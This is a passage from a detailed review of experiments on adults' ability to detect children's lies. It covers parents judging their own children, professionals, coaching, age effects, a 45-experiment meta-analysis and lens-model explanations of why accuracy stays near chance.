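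Average confidence was between 70% and 76% in the three groups, about 20 points above their accuracy.

Parents could have done better without reading their child's face. They could have guessed whether she peeked from what they already knew about her, such as whether she tends to break rules or how much a good mark matters to her. Evans told Brock University that parents want to believe that their child would not cheat, and that a child who did cheat would admit it. But 58 of these 108 children peeked, and 49 of those 58 lied about it, so both beliefs were wrong for most of the children they applied to.

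Some parents may have had doubts they did not want to share, because telling a researcher that their child was lying also meant saying that the child had cheated. If so, the 92% overstates how many parents were convinced. Anonymous answers, or a reward for being right, would help to separate what parents believed from what they said out of loyalty.

### Mothers who heard only true statements

Only one experiment in Gongola's collection, which ends before the experiment by Evans and colleagues, had mothers judge their own children. Talwar, Renaud and Conway (2015) tested 250 children and their mothers with the peeking experiment. Gongola reports that nearly every mother whose child told the truth believed the child, by far the highest accuracy on true statements of any experiment in the collection.

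However, all the statements the mothers judged were true. A mother who can always tell whether her child is lying would believe every one of them, but so would a mother who believes whatever her child says, and the two would differ only when they heard a lie. The experiment therefore measures the false alarm rate, which was close to zero, but not the lie detection rate, so d′ cannot be calculated.

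A lie-detection test can mislead if it includes only truthful children or only liars. The parents tested by Evans and colleagues judged 93% of the 43 truthful children correctly, and would have looked like excellent judges if the experiment had included only those children. Their judgments of the 37 liars showed that they believed nearly everyone. A test with only liars would give a perfect score to anyone who trusts nobody.

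The result, from 250 mothers, is still good evidence that mothers rarely accuse a truthful child of lying in this situation. Strangers make that mistake much more often, and being believed matters to the child.

### Why closeness may not help

Research on adults suggests that familiarity can help lie detection in one way and hurt it in others. *Lie detection*, an overview by the psychologist Aldert Vrij (2004), describes experiments in which people became better at judging whether a stranger was lying after they first saw how that stranger reacted when telling the truth. Yet Vrij found no real support for the idea that people detect the lies of friends or lovers more easily than those of strangers.

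McCornack and Parks developed a model that offers one explanation. As two people grow closer, each becomes more confident of being able to tell when the other is lying. They conclude that the other person would not dare to lie, so they stop looking for signs of it. The model fits the parents' high level of trust, but it fits the confidence figures less well, because all three groups in the experiment by Evans and colleagues were about equally confident, including students judging strangers. The model may still be right, since being confident about one answer is different from being confident that your own child could never fool you.

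Vrij also reports three suggestions by Anderson, Ansfield and DePaulo for why closeness may not help people detect lies. People who are close know so much about each other that they may rely on a rule of thumb instead of looking carefully. They may also be too busy being supportive to watch for signs of a lie. Finally, the liar learns over time what the other person will believe. The second and third suggestions are plausible for family life but can't explain the results with the recordings. The parents watching them did not have to support anyone, and the children could not tailor their lies to a parent because they were answering a researcher.

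Another possibility is that people would rather not learn the truth, which Vrij calls the ostrich effect. A parent has more reason than a stranger to hope that a child did not cheat.

It is also unclear whether parents have the right kind of knowledge for detecting their children's lies. Vrij warns that people behave differently in small talk and in a serious interview, even when they are honest in both, so comparing the two can mislead. A father knows how his daughter talks at dinner, but he may never have seen her answer a stranger's questions about cheating on a test. In the experiments that found a benefit, the viewers also knew they were watching someone tell the truth. A parent's idea of how a child looks when she is honest comes from all the times the parent believed her, including some when she was lying.

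### Adults who work with children

The other two groups in the experiment by Evans and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether experience with children in general helps. The 72 parents who judged other people's children had all raised a child, while the 79 students had not, and both groups were 51% accurate. Jacobs notes in *Parents Can’t Tell When Their Kids Are Lying* that each participant saw 23 true and 23 false answers. With more than 3,000 judgments per group, a four-point advantage for the parents would probably have shown up. Raising a child seems to help little, if at all, in recognising brief denials by older children and teenagers. It might help more with younger children, who have had less practice at lying.

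Teachers know many more children than most parents do, and there is some evidence that they are better at detecting lies. A book excerpt published by VPM (2009), a public broadcaster in Virginia, describes tests in which Talwar's students showed teachers and parents recordings of children talking about bullying. Adults had coached the children who lied. Muir, one of the students, said that teachers score about 60% and get upset that they did not score 100%. This is a remark to journalists about several versions of a test, so it deserves less weight than a published result.

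The teachers also insisted that they would do better with their own pupils. They might, but parents know their own children much better than teachers know their pupils, and this did not help the parents detect lies.

Crossman and Lewis (2006), in *Adults' ability to detect children's lying*, also found signs that working with children helps. Their peeking experiment involved 58 children and 64 adults, according to Gongola. The adults detected these lies no better than people detect adults' lies, and they were very poor at recognising honest statements. But some did better than others, and Crossman and Lewis suggest that relevant experience with children may be the reason. Only some of the adults had such experience, so a few perceptive people could account for the difference. People who choose to work with children may also have understood them better to begin with.

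The poor results on honest statements contrast sharply with the parents' trust. Jacobs mentions a 2009 study in which adults also scored below chance on children's true statements. Adults seem to have no fixed tendency to believe children. They can be very trusting of their own child and quite suspicious of an unfamiliar child who may have broken a rule.

This makes it harder to interpret an advantage for experienced adults, who may just be more trusting, as Bala and colleagues' court judges may have been. Nysse-Carris, Bottoms and Salerno (2011) suggested that professionals may be biased towards believing children because many see speaking up for children as their role. In their experiment, 72 adults judged 12 girls who had witnessed someone else's wrongdoing.

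Vrij, Akehurst, Brown and Mann (2006) used many more children. Gongola lists 142 children and 150 adults, including professionals, in an experiment with coached lies about a game. The adults were more accurate with older children than with younger ones, the opposite of what one would expect if young children's lies were the easiest to detect.

Gongola's twelve experiments with professionals include these three and the first three by Leach and colleagues. The 873 professionals, who included teachers, social workers, police officers and court judges, were right 56.1% of the time on average. Laypeople averaged 53.9% across 40 experiments. The difference, about two more correct answers in every 100, is only just statistically significant.

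Even those two points call for caution, because six of the twelve experiments showed 16 children or fewer. Professionals and laypeople may react differently to a particular child, as the law students and court judges seem to have done with the girls in Bala and colleagues' study. When there are so few children, one or two such reactions can create a difference between the groups. The professionals also have very different jobs. If teachers really score 60% while police and customs officers are at chance, an average of 56% describes neither group well. The existing experiments are too small and too varied to show whether people who work with children have a modest advantage or none.

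### What adults expect a lying child to do

Experience could also help by teaching people what to look for. Vrij, Akehurst and Knight (2006), in *Police Officers', Social Workers', Teachers' and the General Public Beliefs About Deception*, used questionnaires to ask 206 people from these four groups how children aged five and six, adolescents aged 14 and 15, and adults behave when they lie.

All four groups expected liars to be nervous. Participants often said that liars look away and make grooming gestures, such as touching their hair. They also thought that liars struggle to put their lies into words and are not fully committed to what they say. Vrij and colleagues conclude that people associate many more signs with lying than research on deception supports.

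Participants mostly expected the same signs of lying at every age. They also thought that young children were the least likely to control their speech and behavior while lying, and adults the most likely. It is surprising, then, that they did not expect fewer signs from adults, since people who control their behavior should give fewer signs away. They seem to have assumed that all liars behave alike, whatever their age.

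Vrij and colleagues found that teachers differed slightly from the others. Teachers were the most likely to associate signs with lying in young children, and the people who did distinguish between the age groups were most often teachers. This could mean that teachers have noticed something real about young children, or that they are more confident in the same mistaken signs and so would be more likely to suspect a truthful six-year-old who fidgets. A survey of beliefs can't settle this because it doesn't test how well people detect lies.

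Some evidence from police officers suggests that these beliefs do harm. Vrij reports an experiment with Mann and Bull in which officers judged recordings of real suspects. The officers who relied most on the signs that police manuals recommend, such as looking away and fidgeting, were the worst at telling lies from truths. The suspects were not young children, but teachers and social workers look for the same signs in children.

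Because the groups agree, someone who becomes suspicious for a bad reason is unlikely to be challenged by a member of another group, as Vrij and colleagues point out. A teacher may doubt a pupil's account because the boy would not look at her, and pass on her doubts to a social worker, who may then speak to a police officer. If all three watch the boy and reach the same conclusion, they seem to have confirmed it independently. But if they all believe that liars look away, the second and third opinions add very little to the first.

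### Lies that nobody discovers

People can hold mistaken beliefs about lying for decades while living or working with children who lie, most likely because they seldom find out when a child has fooled them. A parent who believes a false denial has no reason to check it, and the child has an incentive to keep quiet.

If a mother is as trusting as the parents in the experiment by Evans and colleagues and hears 100 denials, half of them false, she will believe about 46 of the 50 lies and 46 or 47 of the 50 true denials. Unless something else reveals the truth, she will remember more than 90 answers as honest, though about half of them were lies. Her experience will seem to confirm that her child hardly ever lies, and she will learn nothing from it about how the lies she missed differed from the true denials.

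In real families, parents do discover some lies, such as when a sibling tells them or the missing biscuits turn up under a bed. But the lies they discover tend to be the ones that were badly told or easy to check, so a parent may learn what a clumsy lie looks like and assume that all lies look that way.

*Perceptions of Dishonesty* (Dykstra, Willoughby and Evans, 2020) provides evidence that parents do not know how much their children lie. In a survey of 351 pairs of parents and children aged 8 to 14, parents' reports of their child's lying were unrelated to the child's own reports. If parents found out about most lies, those whose children lied often should have reported more lying. The children may have misreported their lying, which would weaken any relationship, but probably would not eliminate it if parents were well informed.

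Teachers who accept a false excuse have the same problem, as do customs officers who let a smuggler through. A social worker sometimes learns how a case ended, but the outcome may depend partly on her own judgment. If she decides that a child's report is false and closes the case, nobody looks for evidence that she was wrong.

People know when they themselves are lying, but even this does not correct their beliefs about how liars behave. Vrij describes experiments in which people lied and told the truth on camera, then said how they thought they had behaved. They believed they had looked away and moved about more while lying than they really had.

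*Producing deception detection expertise* (Blair, Levine and Vasquez, 2015) describes a training exercise built around three conditions for developing expertise: a regular environment, deliberate practice and accurate feedback. Parents lack at least the last two. They hear many statements from their children, but they rarely deliberately practise judging them, and they find out whether a statement was true in only a few cases.

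If missing feedback is the problem, people should improve when they are told the right answers. Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000) tested this with 32 Canadian parole officers and three groups of students, who judged recordings of people describing true or invented personal experiences. One group of students learned after each judgment whether it was right, a second also received information about signs of lying, and a third received neither. The officers had two days of training, five weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 40% at the start to 77% on the last set of recordings, while the students without feedback reached 63%. Both student groups that received feedback also became more accurate than the group that did not.

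Those students also ended well above 50%, so some of the officers' improvement may have come from practice alone or from an easier last set. Each set contained only six recordings, and only 20 of the officers returned for the second day, so the officers' 77% is a poor guide to how well they would judge other speakers, let alone children. Still, the experiment suggests that feedback can teach people something they had not learned from years of unchecked judgments.

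Experience seems to help more when people often find out later whether they were lied to. Vrij reports that in the experiment with real suspects, officers with more experience interviewing suspects were better at telling lies from truths. A police investigation can produce a witness or a fingerprint that shows whether a suspect lied, but a parent who has only a child's word may never find out.

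## Whether lies get harder to detect as children grow older

The children in the experiments so far ranged from toddlers to sixteen-year-olds, so adults' average accuracy across all of them could hide a large change with age. Young children give their lies away more often than older ones, so adults' accuracy should fall as children get older.

This prediction assumes that adults know which behaviors are signs of deception. Young children's slips help only adults who know this, according to the 2017 journal version of Gongola's thesis, which Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* quotes. Many adults probably don't, as the survey by Vrij and colleagues suggests.

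Accuracy can also fall only so far, because a child who lies perfectly leaves the judge guessing, which gives 50%. If adults score 60% with the youngest children, better lying can lower their score by at most ten points. An average well below 50% would mean that adults find the lies more believable than the truth.

### Faces and museum visits

An experiment on lies about the taste of a drink gave early support to the prediction that lies get harder to detect as children grow older. In *Detection of Deception in Adults and Children via Facial Expressions*, Feldman, Jenkins and Popoola (1979) secretly filmed 36 first graders, seventh graders and college students while they lied or told the truth, some to an adult and some alone. Adults who saw only their faces judged the first graders, who are usually six or seven, more accurately than the seventh graders and college students, whom they judged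 about equally badly.

If the three groups were the same size, each had only 12 people. The lie may also have been unusually easy to see in a face, because someone who has just tasted a drink has a fresh reaction to hide, unlike a child who denies having looked at a toy a minute ago. Morency and Krauss (1982) also found that adults judged first graders' faces very accurately, but Gongola left both experiments out of the meta-analysis because the judges heard no sound. The experiments are evidence that young children control their faces poorly, but weaker evidence that adults can tell when a young child is lying if they can also hear the child.

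In Westcott, Davies and Clifford (1991), adults heard children aged seven to eight and ten to eleven describe a trip to the Natural History Museum in Britain, though some of the children had only watched a video of it. The adults were right 59% of the time and did better with the younger children and with boys. There were only 32 children, so a few poor liars in the younger group could have produced the age difference. The adults tended to believe the children, and they did better with the younger group because they caught more of its lies. That could mean the younger children lied less well or the adults trusted them less.

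### Accounts of injuries

A much larger experiment lets us separate the two explanations. *Adults' Detection of Deception in Children* (Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues, 2015) used interviews with 96 children about an injury that needed emergency hospital treatment. Half of the children had really had such an injury, and the other half had never had one but pretended they had. In each group, parents coached half of the children, practising the story with them for 10 to 20 minutes a day over four days.

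The judges were 1,074 students, who each read a transcript of one interview and so could not see whether the child fidgeted or looked away. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments. The d′ values in the last two rows are calculated from these percentages.

| | Ages 5–7 | Ages 8–10 | Ages 11–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, no coaching | 60% | 54% | 51% |
| True accounts, no coaching | 46% | 51% | 48% |
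| Lies, coached | 65% | 35% | 33% |
| True accounts, coached | 54% | 71% | 49% |
| All accounts | 57% | 51% | 45% |
| d′, no coaching | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| d′, coached | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.46 |

The students caught the lies of the five- to seven-year-olds more often than chance, with or without coaching, but they also disbelieved about half of this group's true accounts. They called about 56% of all the group's accounts lies, and guessing at random at that rate would have caught 56% of the lies. The students caught about 63%, so roughly half of their lead over 50% came from their tendency to call accounts lies.

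Age made no significant difference to accuracy for uncoached accounts (p = .40, so a difference at least this large would be quite common if age had no effect), and d′ was close to zero in all three age groups. The effect of age came almost entirely from the coached accounts, where d′ fell by nearly one point between the youngest and the oldest children. At ages 11 to 14, d′ for coached accounts was clearly negative because the students believed 67% of the lies but only 49% of the true accounts.

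These figures are less precise than they look because, although about 90 students judged the accounts in each condition, the accounts came from only eight children. If we assume that believability varies between children with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of each percentage is about 7.5 points, rather than the 5 points we would get by considering only the number of students. A 60% detection rate for the youngest children's uncoached lies could then easily be due to chance. The decline with age among coached children is larger, so it is probably not due to chance.

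The youngest liars may have been easier to catch because they contradicted themselves or said things that were hard to believe. Coaching may even have made lying harder for them, because they had to remember their parents' suggestions as well as their own story while answering questions. Warren and colleagues consider whether the youngest children were easier to catch just because they said less. Their interviews averaged 257 words, compared with 292 for the eight- to ten-year-olds and 401 for the oldest group. This may be a weaker explanation, because the students judged the eight- to ten-year-olds quite differently from the youngest, even though the two groups said almost the same amount.

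### What coaching changes

An earlier experiment by the same research group helps separate the effect of a parent's help from that of time to prepare. *Detecting Children's Lies* (Warren, Dodd and colleagues, 2012) matched each of eight injured children who told the truth with three children of the same age and sex who made up a similar injury. One of the three invented the story on the spot, another had a day to think about it alone, and the third practised it with a parent for four days. Then 514 students each read one of the 32 interviews.

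The students caught 50% of the lies invented on the spot and 50% of those prepared alone, so a day of thinking did not make the children's lies harder to detect. They caught only 26% of the coached lies. They believed 48% of the true accounts, so they were much more likely to believe a coached lie than a true account from a child who had recently been in an emergency room.

Warren and colleagues counted the words, people, places, actions and emotions in the interviews and found no differences between the four conditions, so saying more does not explain why coached children were believed. They suggest that parents pointed out inconsistencies during practice that a child preparing alone may not notice.

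There is some evidence, though, that even a little preparation can help older children lie without being detected. When Strömwall, Granhag and Landström (2007) gave 11- to 13-year-olds seven minutes to prepare, adults' accuracy was about 47%, compared with about 56% without preparation. Those adults watched video clips of single statements, while the students read whole interviews.

Age made little difference in the 2012 experiment. The students caught 24% of the coached lies told by eight- and nine-year-olds and 27% of those told by 12- to 14-year-olds. Similarly, in the later results, coaching worked about equally well at ages 8 to 10 and 11 to 14, and failed only with younger children. Detection of coached lies seems to drop at around age seven or eight rather than decline steadily, though each of these groups contained very few children.

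The 2012 experiment had no coached children who told the truth, so it could not show whether coaching makes all accounts more believable or only lies. The later experiment included such children, and at ages 8 to 10 coaching raised belief in true accounts from 51% to 71%, as well as raising belief in lies. Similarly, Pezdek and colleagues (2004) found that children who had talked with a parent about a painful medical examination they had undergone gave more believable accounts of it than those who had not. Going over a real event with a parent may therefore help a child to be believed, and adults cannot conclude that a child's story is false just because it is well organised.

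At ages 11 to 14, coaching made children's lies more believable but did not do the same for their true accounts. Warren and colleagues suggest that practice may have made true accounts sound too perfect, or that parents may have put less effort into a story their child already knew. Nobody recorded the practice sessions, so these explanations can't be checked.

It is less clear that coaching generally fails to help young children lie convincingly. Talwar, Lee, Bala and Lindsay (2006) had parents coach children aged four to seven to tell a true or invented story about an event such as a fishing trip. Adults who watched the recordings believed 72.5% of the children and were right 51% of the time. If half the stories were invented, the adults caught about 28% of the lies, far below the 65% for coached children of nearly the same age in the injury experiment.

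The two experiments differed in several ways. The stories in the experiment by Talwar and her colleagues were mostly about pleasant events, which may be easier for a young child to invent than a hospital visit. Adults in that experiment also saw the children instead of reading their words, and may have found them charming. Experiments that measured only whether children could keep up a coached lie also had differing results. In one by Tate, Warren and Hess (1992), 7 of 20 children aged two to eight kept up a lie about a toy throughout a conversation, whereas Lyon and colleagues (2008) found that four- to seven-year-olds were very good at describing how they had played with a toy house when they hadn't. In both of these experiments, older children did better than younger ones.

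When Gongola pooled the experiments, accuracy did not differ significantly between coached lies and lies that children made up themselves (p = .24). This is compatible with the large effects in the injury experiments. If coaching makes adults more willing to believe both lies and true accounts, they will miss more lies but accuse fewer truthful children, which can leave overall accuracy unchanged. In the 2015 experiment, coaching lowered the lie detection rate from 55% to 43% but raised accuracy on true accounts from 48% to 57%, so overall accuracy barely changed. The pooled analysis also compared experiments that used different children and stories, and it could easily miss an effect that depends on age.

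### How suspicion can look like an age effect

Edelstein, Luten, Ekman and Goodman (2006) compared children and adults, using the same judges and the same kind of lie for both. Ten children aged five to seven and ten adults aged 18 to 24 each played with a research assistant, who touched half of them on the bare stomach, nose and neck as part of a game. About two weeks later, an interviewer asked everyone the same 30 questions. Those whom the assistant had touched told the truth, while the others lied and said that he had touched them too.

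The judges were 144 students, who watched all 20 interviews, each about five minutes long. They knew each speaker's age but not how many speakers were lying.

The students could not tell liars from truth-tellers in either age group. Their accuracy was 50% with both children and adults, and their average d′ was 0.001 for children and 0.006 for adults. They caught significantly more of the children's lies than of the adults', but were also significantly worse at recognising when children were telling the truth, because they were less inclined to believe children.

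Suppose a judge who can't tell lies from truths calls 50% of children's statements and 40% of adults' statements lies. She will catch 50% of the children's lies and 40% of the adults', a ten-point difference that has nothing to do with how well either group lies. Her false alarm rate, the share of true statements she calls lies, will also be ten points higher for the children.

With 144 judges, the experiment could have detected a fairly small difference in d′, about 0.2, for these particular speakers. Its results are weaker evidence about children in general, because only five of the children were lying.

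Individual scores ran from 10% to 90%, and students who did well with the children also tended to do well with the adults (a correlation of .39), so the average of 50% did not come from everyone guessing. One explanation is that each student looked for the same signs at both ages, and some happened to pick the right signs while others picked the wrong ones. This would fit the survey by Vrij and colleagues, in which people mostly expected liars of every age to behave alike. But each group had only ten speakers, so the correlation may depend heavily on who they were.

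Edelstein and her colleagues suggest that bias may also explain earlier reports that younger children are easier to catch lying. This is a reasonable worry about the museum experiment, where the judges' advantage with younger children was in detecting lies. Bias explains only part of the result for the youngest children in the injury experiment, because d′, which corrects for false alarms, was still nearly 0.5 for their coached accounts.

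Vrij, Akehurst, Brown and Mann found the opposite result with coached lies about a game. Bias can't explain it, because overall accuracy was higher with older children. A few unusual speakers are also unlikely to be responsible, since the experiment included more children than the injury experiment. Coaching should, if anything, have made the older children's lies harder to detect.

One possible reason is that young children move a lot whether or not they are lying. Warren and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Vrij and colleagues in which five- and six-year-olds moved nearly twice as much as adults. If the amount of movement varies greatly between young children for reasons unrelated to honesty, adults who take it as a sign of lying will make more mistakes with them. The students in the injury experiment read transcripts, so they could not make this mistake, which may be why that experiment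 had the opposite result. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing some adults recordings of the same children at different ages and giving others only the transcripts.

### The comparisons taken together

Of the 45 experiments in Gongola's collection, 16 compared younger with older children. Many found no difference in adults' accuracy, while some found adults more accurate with younger children and others found them more accurate with older children. The younger group was aged three to five in some experiments and six to eight in others. Gongola therefore sorted the children into three new age groups and averaged the adults' accuracy for each.

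| Age of children | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between results |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 60.1% | 6.7 points |
| 6–9 | 56.7% | 7.9 points |
| 10–15 | 52.5% | 10.9 points |

Average accuracy falls with age as predicted, by nearly eight points from the youngest group to the oldest. Overall accuracy counts both lies and true statements, so if the experiments used about as many of each, greater suspicion of young children would not produce the decline by itself. But the three averages come partly from different experiments, and accuracy would seem to fall with age if those with the youngest children happened to use easier lies or longer recordings.

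The overall test gave p = .061, just above the usual significance threshold of .05. As Gongola describes it, this test compared the size of the age effect across three kinds of experiment: those with the youngest and middle groups, those with the middle and oldest groups, and those with all three. It is therefore a rather indirect test of whether accuracy declines as children get older. The eight experiments that compared only the two younger groups showed no significant difference (p = .73), and neither did the three that compared only the two older groups (p = .94).

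The best evidence that adults' accuracy declines as children get older comes from the five experiments that included all three age groups, because adults in each experiment judged the same kind of lie at every age. They were 0.238 standard deviations more accurate with the youngest children than with the oldest (95% confidence interval 0.112 to 0.356), which is a small effect by the usual conventions. This amounts to about four percentage points if judges' scores vary as much as they did in Edelstein and her colleagues' study, where the standard deviation for students judging children was 18 points.

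The thesis describes the results as "trending in the expected developmental direction". The journal version is more cautious. Its abstract, which Palo Alto University reproduces, does not mention a trend and reports that age had no significant effect on how well adults could tell truths from lies. The text adds that adults in the five experiments were more accurate "only with the youngest age group relative to the oldest". Both versions call the analysis exploratory.

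The age trend is therefore weak. Adults probably do slightly better with children under six than with children over ten, but the evidence does not establish a steady decline, and one of the larger experiments suggests the opposite trend. Adults' advantage with younger children also seems much smaller than the change in the children's behavior. The share of liars who name the hidden toy is about 30 percentage points lower at age six or seven than at three or four, while adults' average accuracy falls by only about three points between Gongola's two younger groups. Even at 60% accuracy, an adult would misjudge two out of five statements by three- to five-year-olds.

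## What 45 experiments show together, and why adults do badly

Adults judge roughly 54% of children's statements correctly, the same average as for statements by other adults. Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas published this figure in 2017 in the journal version of Gongola's thesis, which Palo Alto University summarises. Their analysis combines 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged 1,858 children aged 3 to 15.

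The three researchers looked for studies from before September 2015, and Gongola also emailed authors asking for unpublished results. They included an experiment if adults judged children's deliberate lies or true statements, could hear the children speak, and had no polygraph or scoring system. The experiment also had to report how often the adults were right or wrong. Five of the 45 experiments were unpublished, and half dated from 2007 or later.

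### Children compared with adults

The table compares these results with Bond and DePaulo's for adult speakers. The last two rows follow from the two above them, assuming half the statements were lies.

| | Children's statements | Adults' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| True statements believed | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| Lies detected | 47.5% | 47.6% |
| d′ | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Statements called lies | 42% | 43% |

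If children gave themselves away in ways that adults could use, d′ should be much higher for children's statements than for adults'. The gap of 0.06 is too small to support that idea, and it disappears in the thesis version of the analysis. There, Gongola reported that adults correctly judged 59.7% of children's true statements and 49.4% of their lies, which gives a d′ of 0.23, the same as for adults' statements.

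Lies that require invention were not easier to detect either. According to the thesis, adults caught 50% of false reports and 47% of false denials, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .66). Accuracy was also similar across peeking experiments, invented events, touching games and wrongdoing that the child had witnessed (p = .82). This is surprising, since a false denial is much easier to tell than an invented story. But the comparisons are between different experiments, and many of the children who told longer stories had an adult's help.

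Adults' overall accuracy was slightly but significantly above 50%, although the headline of Palo Alto University's summary puts it at chance. Only their lie detection rate was not significantly above 50%. That rate should be compared with 42%, because adults called only about 42% of the statements lies, and someone who made that many accusations at random would catch 42% of the lies. The adults caught 47.5%, so they have a little skill at detecting lies.

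Neither a judge's job nor their confidence predicts accuracy well. Professionals averaged 56% accuracy and laypeople 54%. In the 17 experiments that measured confidence, Gongola found a correlation of 0.068 between confidence and accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.136). If judges' scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, as they did among the students who judged children for Edelstein and her colleagues, someone whose confidence is one standard deviation above average would score about 1.2 points above the average judge.

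### What an accusation is worth

On average, adults say that 47.5% of lying children and 36.2% of truthful children are lying. They are therefore about 1.3 times as likely to say a child is lying when that is true as when it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

An adult's accusation should multiply our odds that the child was lying by 1.3. If a lie and a true statement were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a lie rises from 50% to 57%. If the adult believes the child instead, it falls to 45%.

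When only 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, accusations against children are about as unreliable as those against adults in the earlier example. Judges would make roughly 373 accusations, and 13% of them would be right. About 8% of the statements they believed would be lies. The probability of a lie was 10% to begin with, so an adult's judgment only raises it to 13% or lowers it to 8%.

These adults would judge 62% of the 1,000 statements correctly, while someone who believed every child would judge 90% correctly. But that person would miss every lie, which could be disastrous if the lies are false denials of abuse.

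Asking more people helps less than one might hope. Starting from a 10% chance that a child is lying, it would take nine independent accusers, with nobody disagreeing, to make a lie more likely than not. But people who watch the same child will often form the same mistaken impression. Science News reports Bond and DePaulo's finding that people believe liars who seem credible more often than truthful speakers who don't. That finding is about adult speakers, but the girl in the mock courtroom who truthfully described a wedding didn't seem credible either, and a larger panel of law students would have been just as wrong about her.

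### Weak signs or wrong signs

Adults may do badly because lying barely changes how people behave, or because adults look for the wrong changes. Hartwig and Bond tried to measure how much each contributes in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011). Most of this research uses college students as speakers, but Hartwig and Bond also included some experiments with children.

The analysis used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for judgments that rest on uncertain signs, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms. The model compares how closely a sign is related to lying with how closely it is related to being judged a liar. The amount of detail in a statement has a correlation of −.20 with lying, so liars give somewhat fewer details. Its correlation with being judged a liar is −.37. Judges are right to suspect a vague story, but they give vagueness too much weight.

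People's stated beliefs about lying are inaccurate. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries, in 51 of which the most frequently reported belief was that lying is linked to gaze. Looking away has a correlation of only .05 with lying, and the amount of eye contact has none. But people don't seem to rely especially heavily on gaze when they judge a real speaker. Looking away had a correlation of .28 with being judged a liar, close to the median of .25 for all 66 signs. The correlations were much stronger for seeming incompetent (.59) and seeming ambivalent (.49).

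Across 57 signs, judges tended to rely most on the ones most closely related to lying (r = .59). The match was closer (r = .72) when Hartwig and Bond used only samples in which the same researchers had measured how signs related both to lying and to being judged a liar. Judges mostly erred by giving signs too much weight. The average strength of a sign's relationship with being judged a liar was .25, compared with only .09 for its relationship with lying.

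Hartwig and Bond then split accuracy into three factors, all of them correlations:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The first factor is how well several signs together predict whether someone is lying. The second is how well the same signs predict whether a judge will call that person a liar. The match is the correlation between these two predictions, and it would be 1 if judges gave the signs the right relative weights.

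If judges weighted the signs perfectly, their accuracy would rise only from .21 to about .23. If they weighted the signs as they do now, but the signs predicted lying twice as well, accuracy would double to .42. Across 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, the signs were better, predicting the right answer with a correlation of .80, and average accuracy was .56.

The figure of .93 is less certain than it looks. Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of experiments. They also assumed that what the signs fail to explain about lying is unrelated to what they fail to explain about judgments. When they replaced this assumption with values from research on other judgments, the match fell to between .73 and .86. Even at .73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27, so the weakness of the signs would still be the main problem.

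Research on training also suggests that looking for the wrong signs is not the main problem. If it were, teaching people the right signs should help a great deal, but Hartwig and Bond report that such training has had little or no effect. In one experiment, even training in signs unrelated to lying helped slightly, perhaps because it made people try harder. The parole officers who improved after training are an exception, but that experiment was small.

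Still, adults may be misreading some children. Seeming competent was more closely related to being believed than any other impression, yet its correlation with lying was only −.02 (based on just 90 speakers). A shy or confused child may seem incompetent even when she is telling the truth, and adults who judge her by that impression would wrongly suspect her. In Leach and colleagues' experiment, individual students' scores were consistent, which may also mean that some people misread signs.

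Most of the other evidence from children fits the explanation that the signs of lying are weak. Moral discussions and promises seemed to make children's lies easier to detect, and the question about the hidden toy certainly did, even though nobody had taught the adults what to look for. Hartwig and Bond conclude that making liars and truthful people behave differently from each other, for instance by changing the questions, is more useful than teaching judges what to watch for.

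### Believing by default

*The Brunswik Lens Model*, an article on deception and autism, describes the truth-default theory of the communication researcher Timothy Levine. In this theory, people assume that a statement is true until something makes them suspicious, such as several apparent signs of lying at once. They then examine the statement more closely, and go back to believing it unless their suspicion passes a threshold.

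The theory explains well why adults recognise more true statements than lies, a difference that *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* attributes to truth bias. But, as with adult speakers, the bias explains very little of the low overall accuracy. With a d′ of 0.29, an unbiased judge would be right 55.8% of the time, barely more than the 55.7% average of the adults' accuracy rates for truths and lies.

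Domagalski, Gongola and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting children's true and false denials of wrongdoing*, tested what happens when adults stop believing children by default. They used recorded interviews with children aged four to seven who had just played with a man and some toys. For half of the children, two toys broke, and the man asked them to keep it secret. The researchers chose four children who denied to the interviewer that any toys had broken, two of them truthfully, and showed their recordings to 285 adults. The adults recognised 62% of the true denials but only 43% of the false ones.

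Another 410 adults watched the same four children after reading that two of them were lying. These adults called about half of the denials lies, so their truth bias disappeared. They caught more of the lies than the first group did, but they also accused more of the truthful children, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different.

Domagalski and colleagues describe a similar result from the experiment in which parents coached children aged four to seven. Mock jurors who saw only a child's first, direct questioning tended to believe the child. Jurors who also saw the cross-examination did not show this tendency, but their accuracy was still low.

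The adults saw only four children, which is a serious limitation. The researchers also had to choose children who kept up their denials through every question, so the two liars were probably better at lying than most. In a related experiment with children of the same age, about 80% eventually told the interviewer that a toy had broken. The adults might have done better with less determined liars.

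Adults also don't believe all children equally. Zanette, Hagi Hussein and Malloy (2023), in *Adult’s veracity judgments of Black and White children’s statements*, gave 593 Black and White Americans invented stories in which a teacher suspects a seven-year-old of cheating on a spelling test or damaging a laptop, and the child denies it. Both groups of adults leaned towards believing the child when the photo beside the story showed a Black child, but not when it showed a White child. The size of this bias depended on how much the adults wanted to avoid prejudice, and why. This suggests that some of them adjusted their answers to avoid being or seeming unfair, rather than believing by default. The stories had no true answer, so the experiment measured bias but not accuracy.

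An interviewer's words can also make adults more trusting. In some investigations, the interviewer tells the child that the suspect has already described everything that happened and wants the child to tell the truth. Gongola, Scurich and Lyon (2018), in *Effects of the putative confession instruction*, showed 299 adults recordings of children responding to this instruction. The adults found true and false answers equally credible and became worse at recognising false denials. They seem to have trusted children who went on lying because they assumed the instruction would make children honest. The adults in Leach and colleagues' experiment didn't have a similar reason to be more trusting, because they did not see the children promise.

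All these adults knew they were supposed to decide whether a child was lying, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. A teacher collecting homework may not be thinking about lies at all, and could miss many more than the average of 47.5% suggests.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

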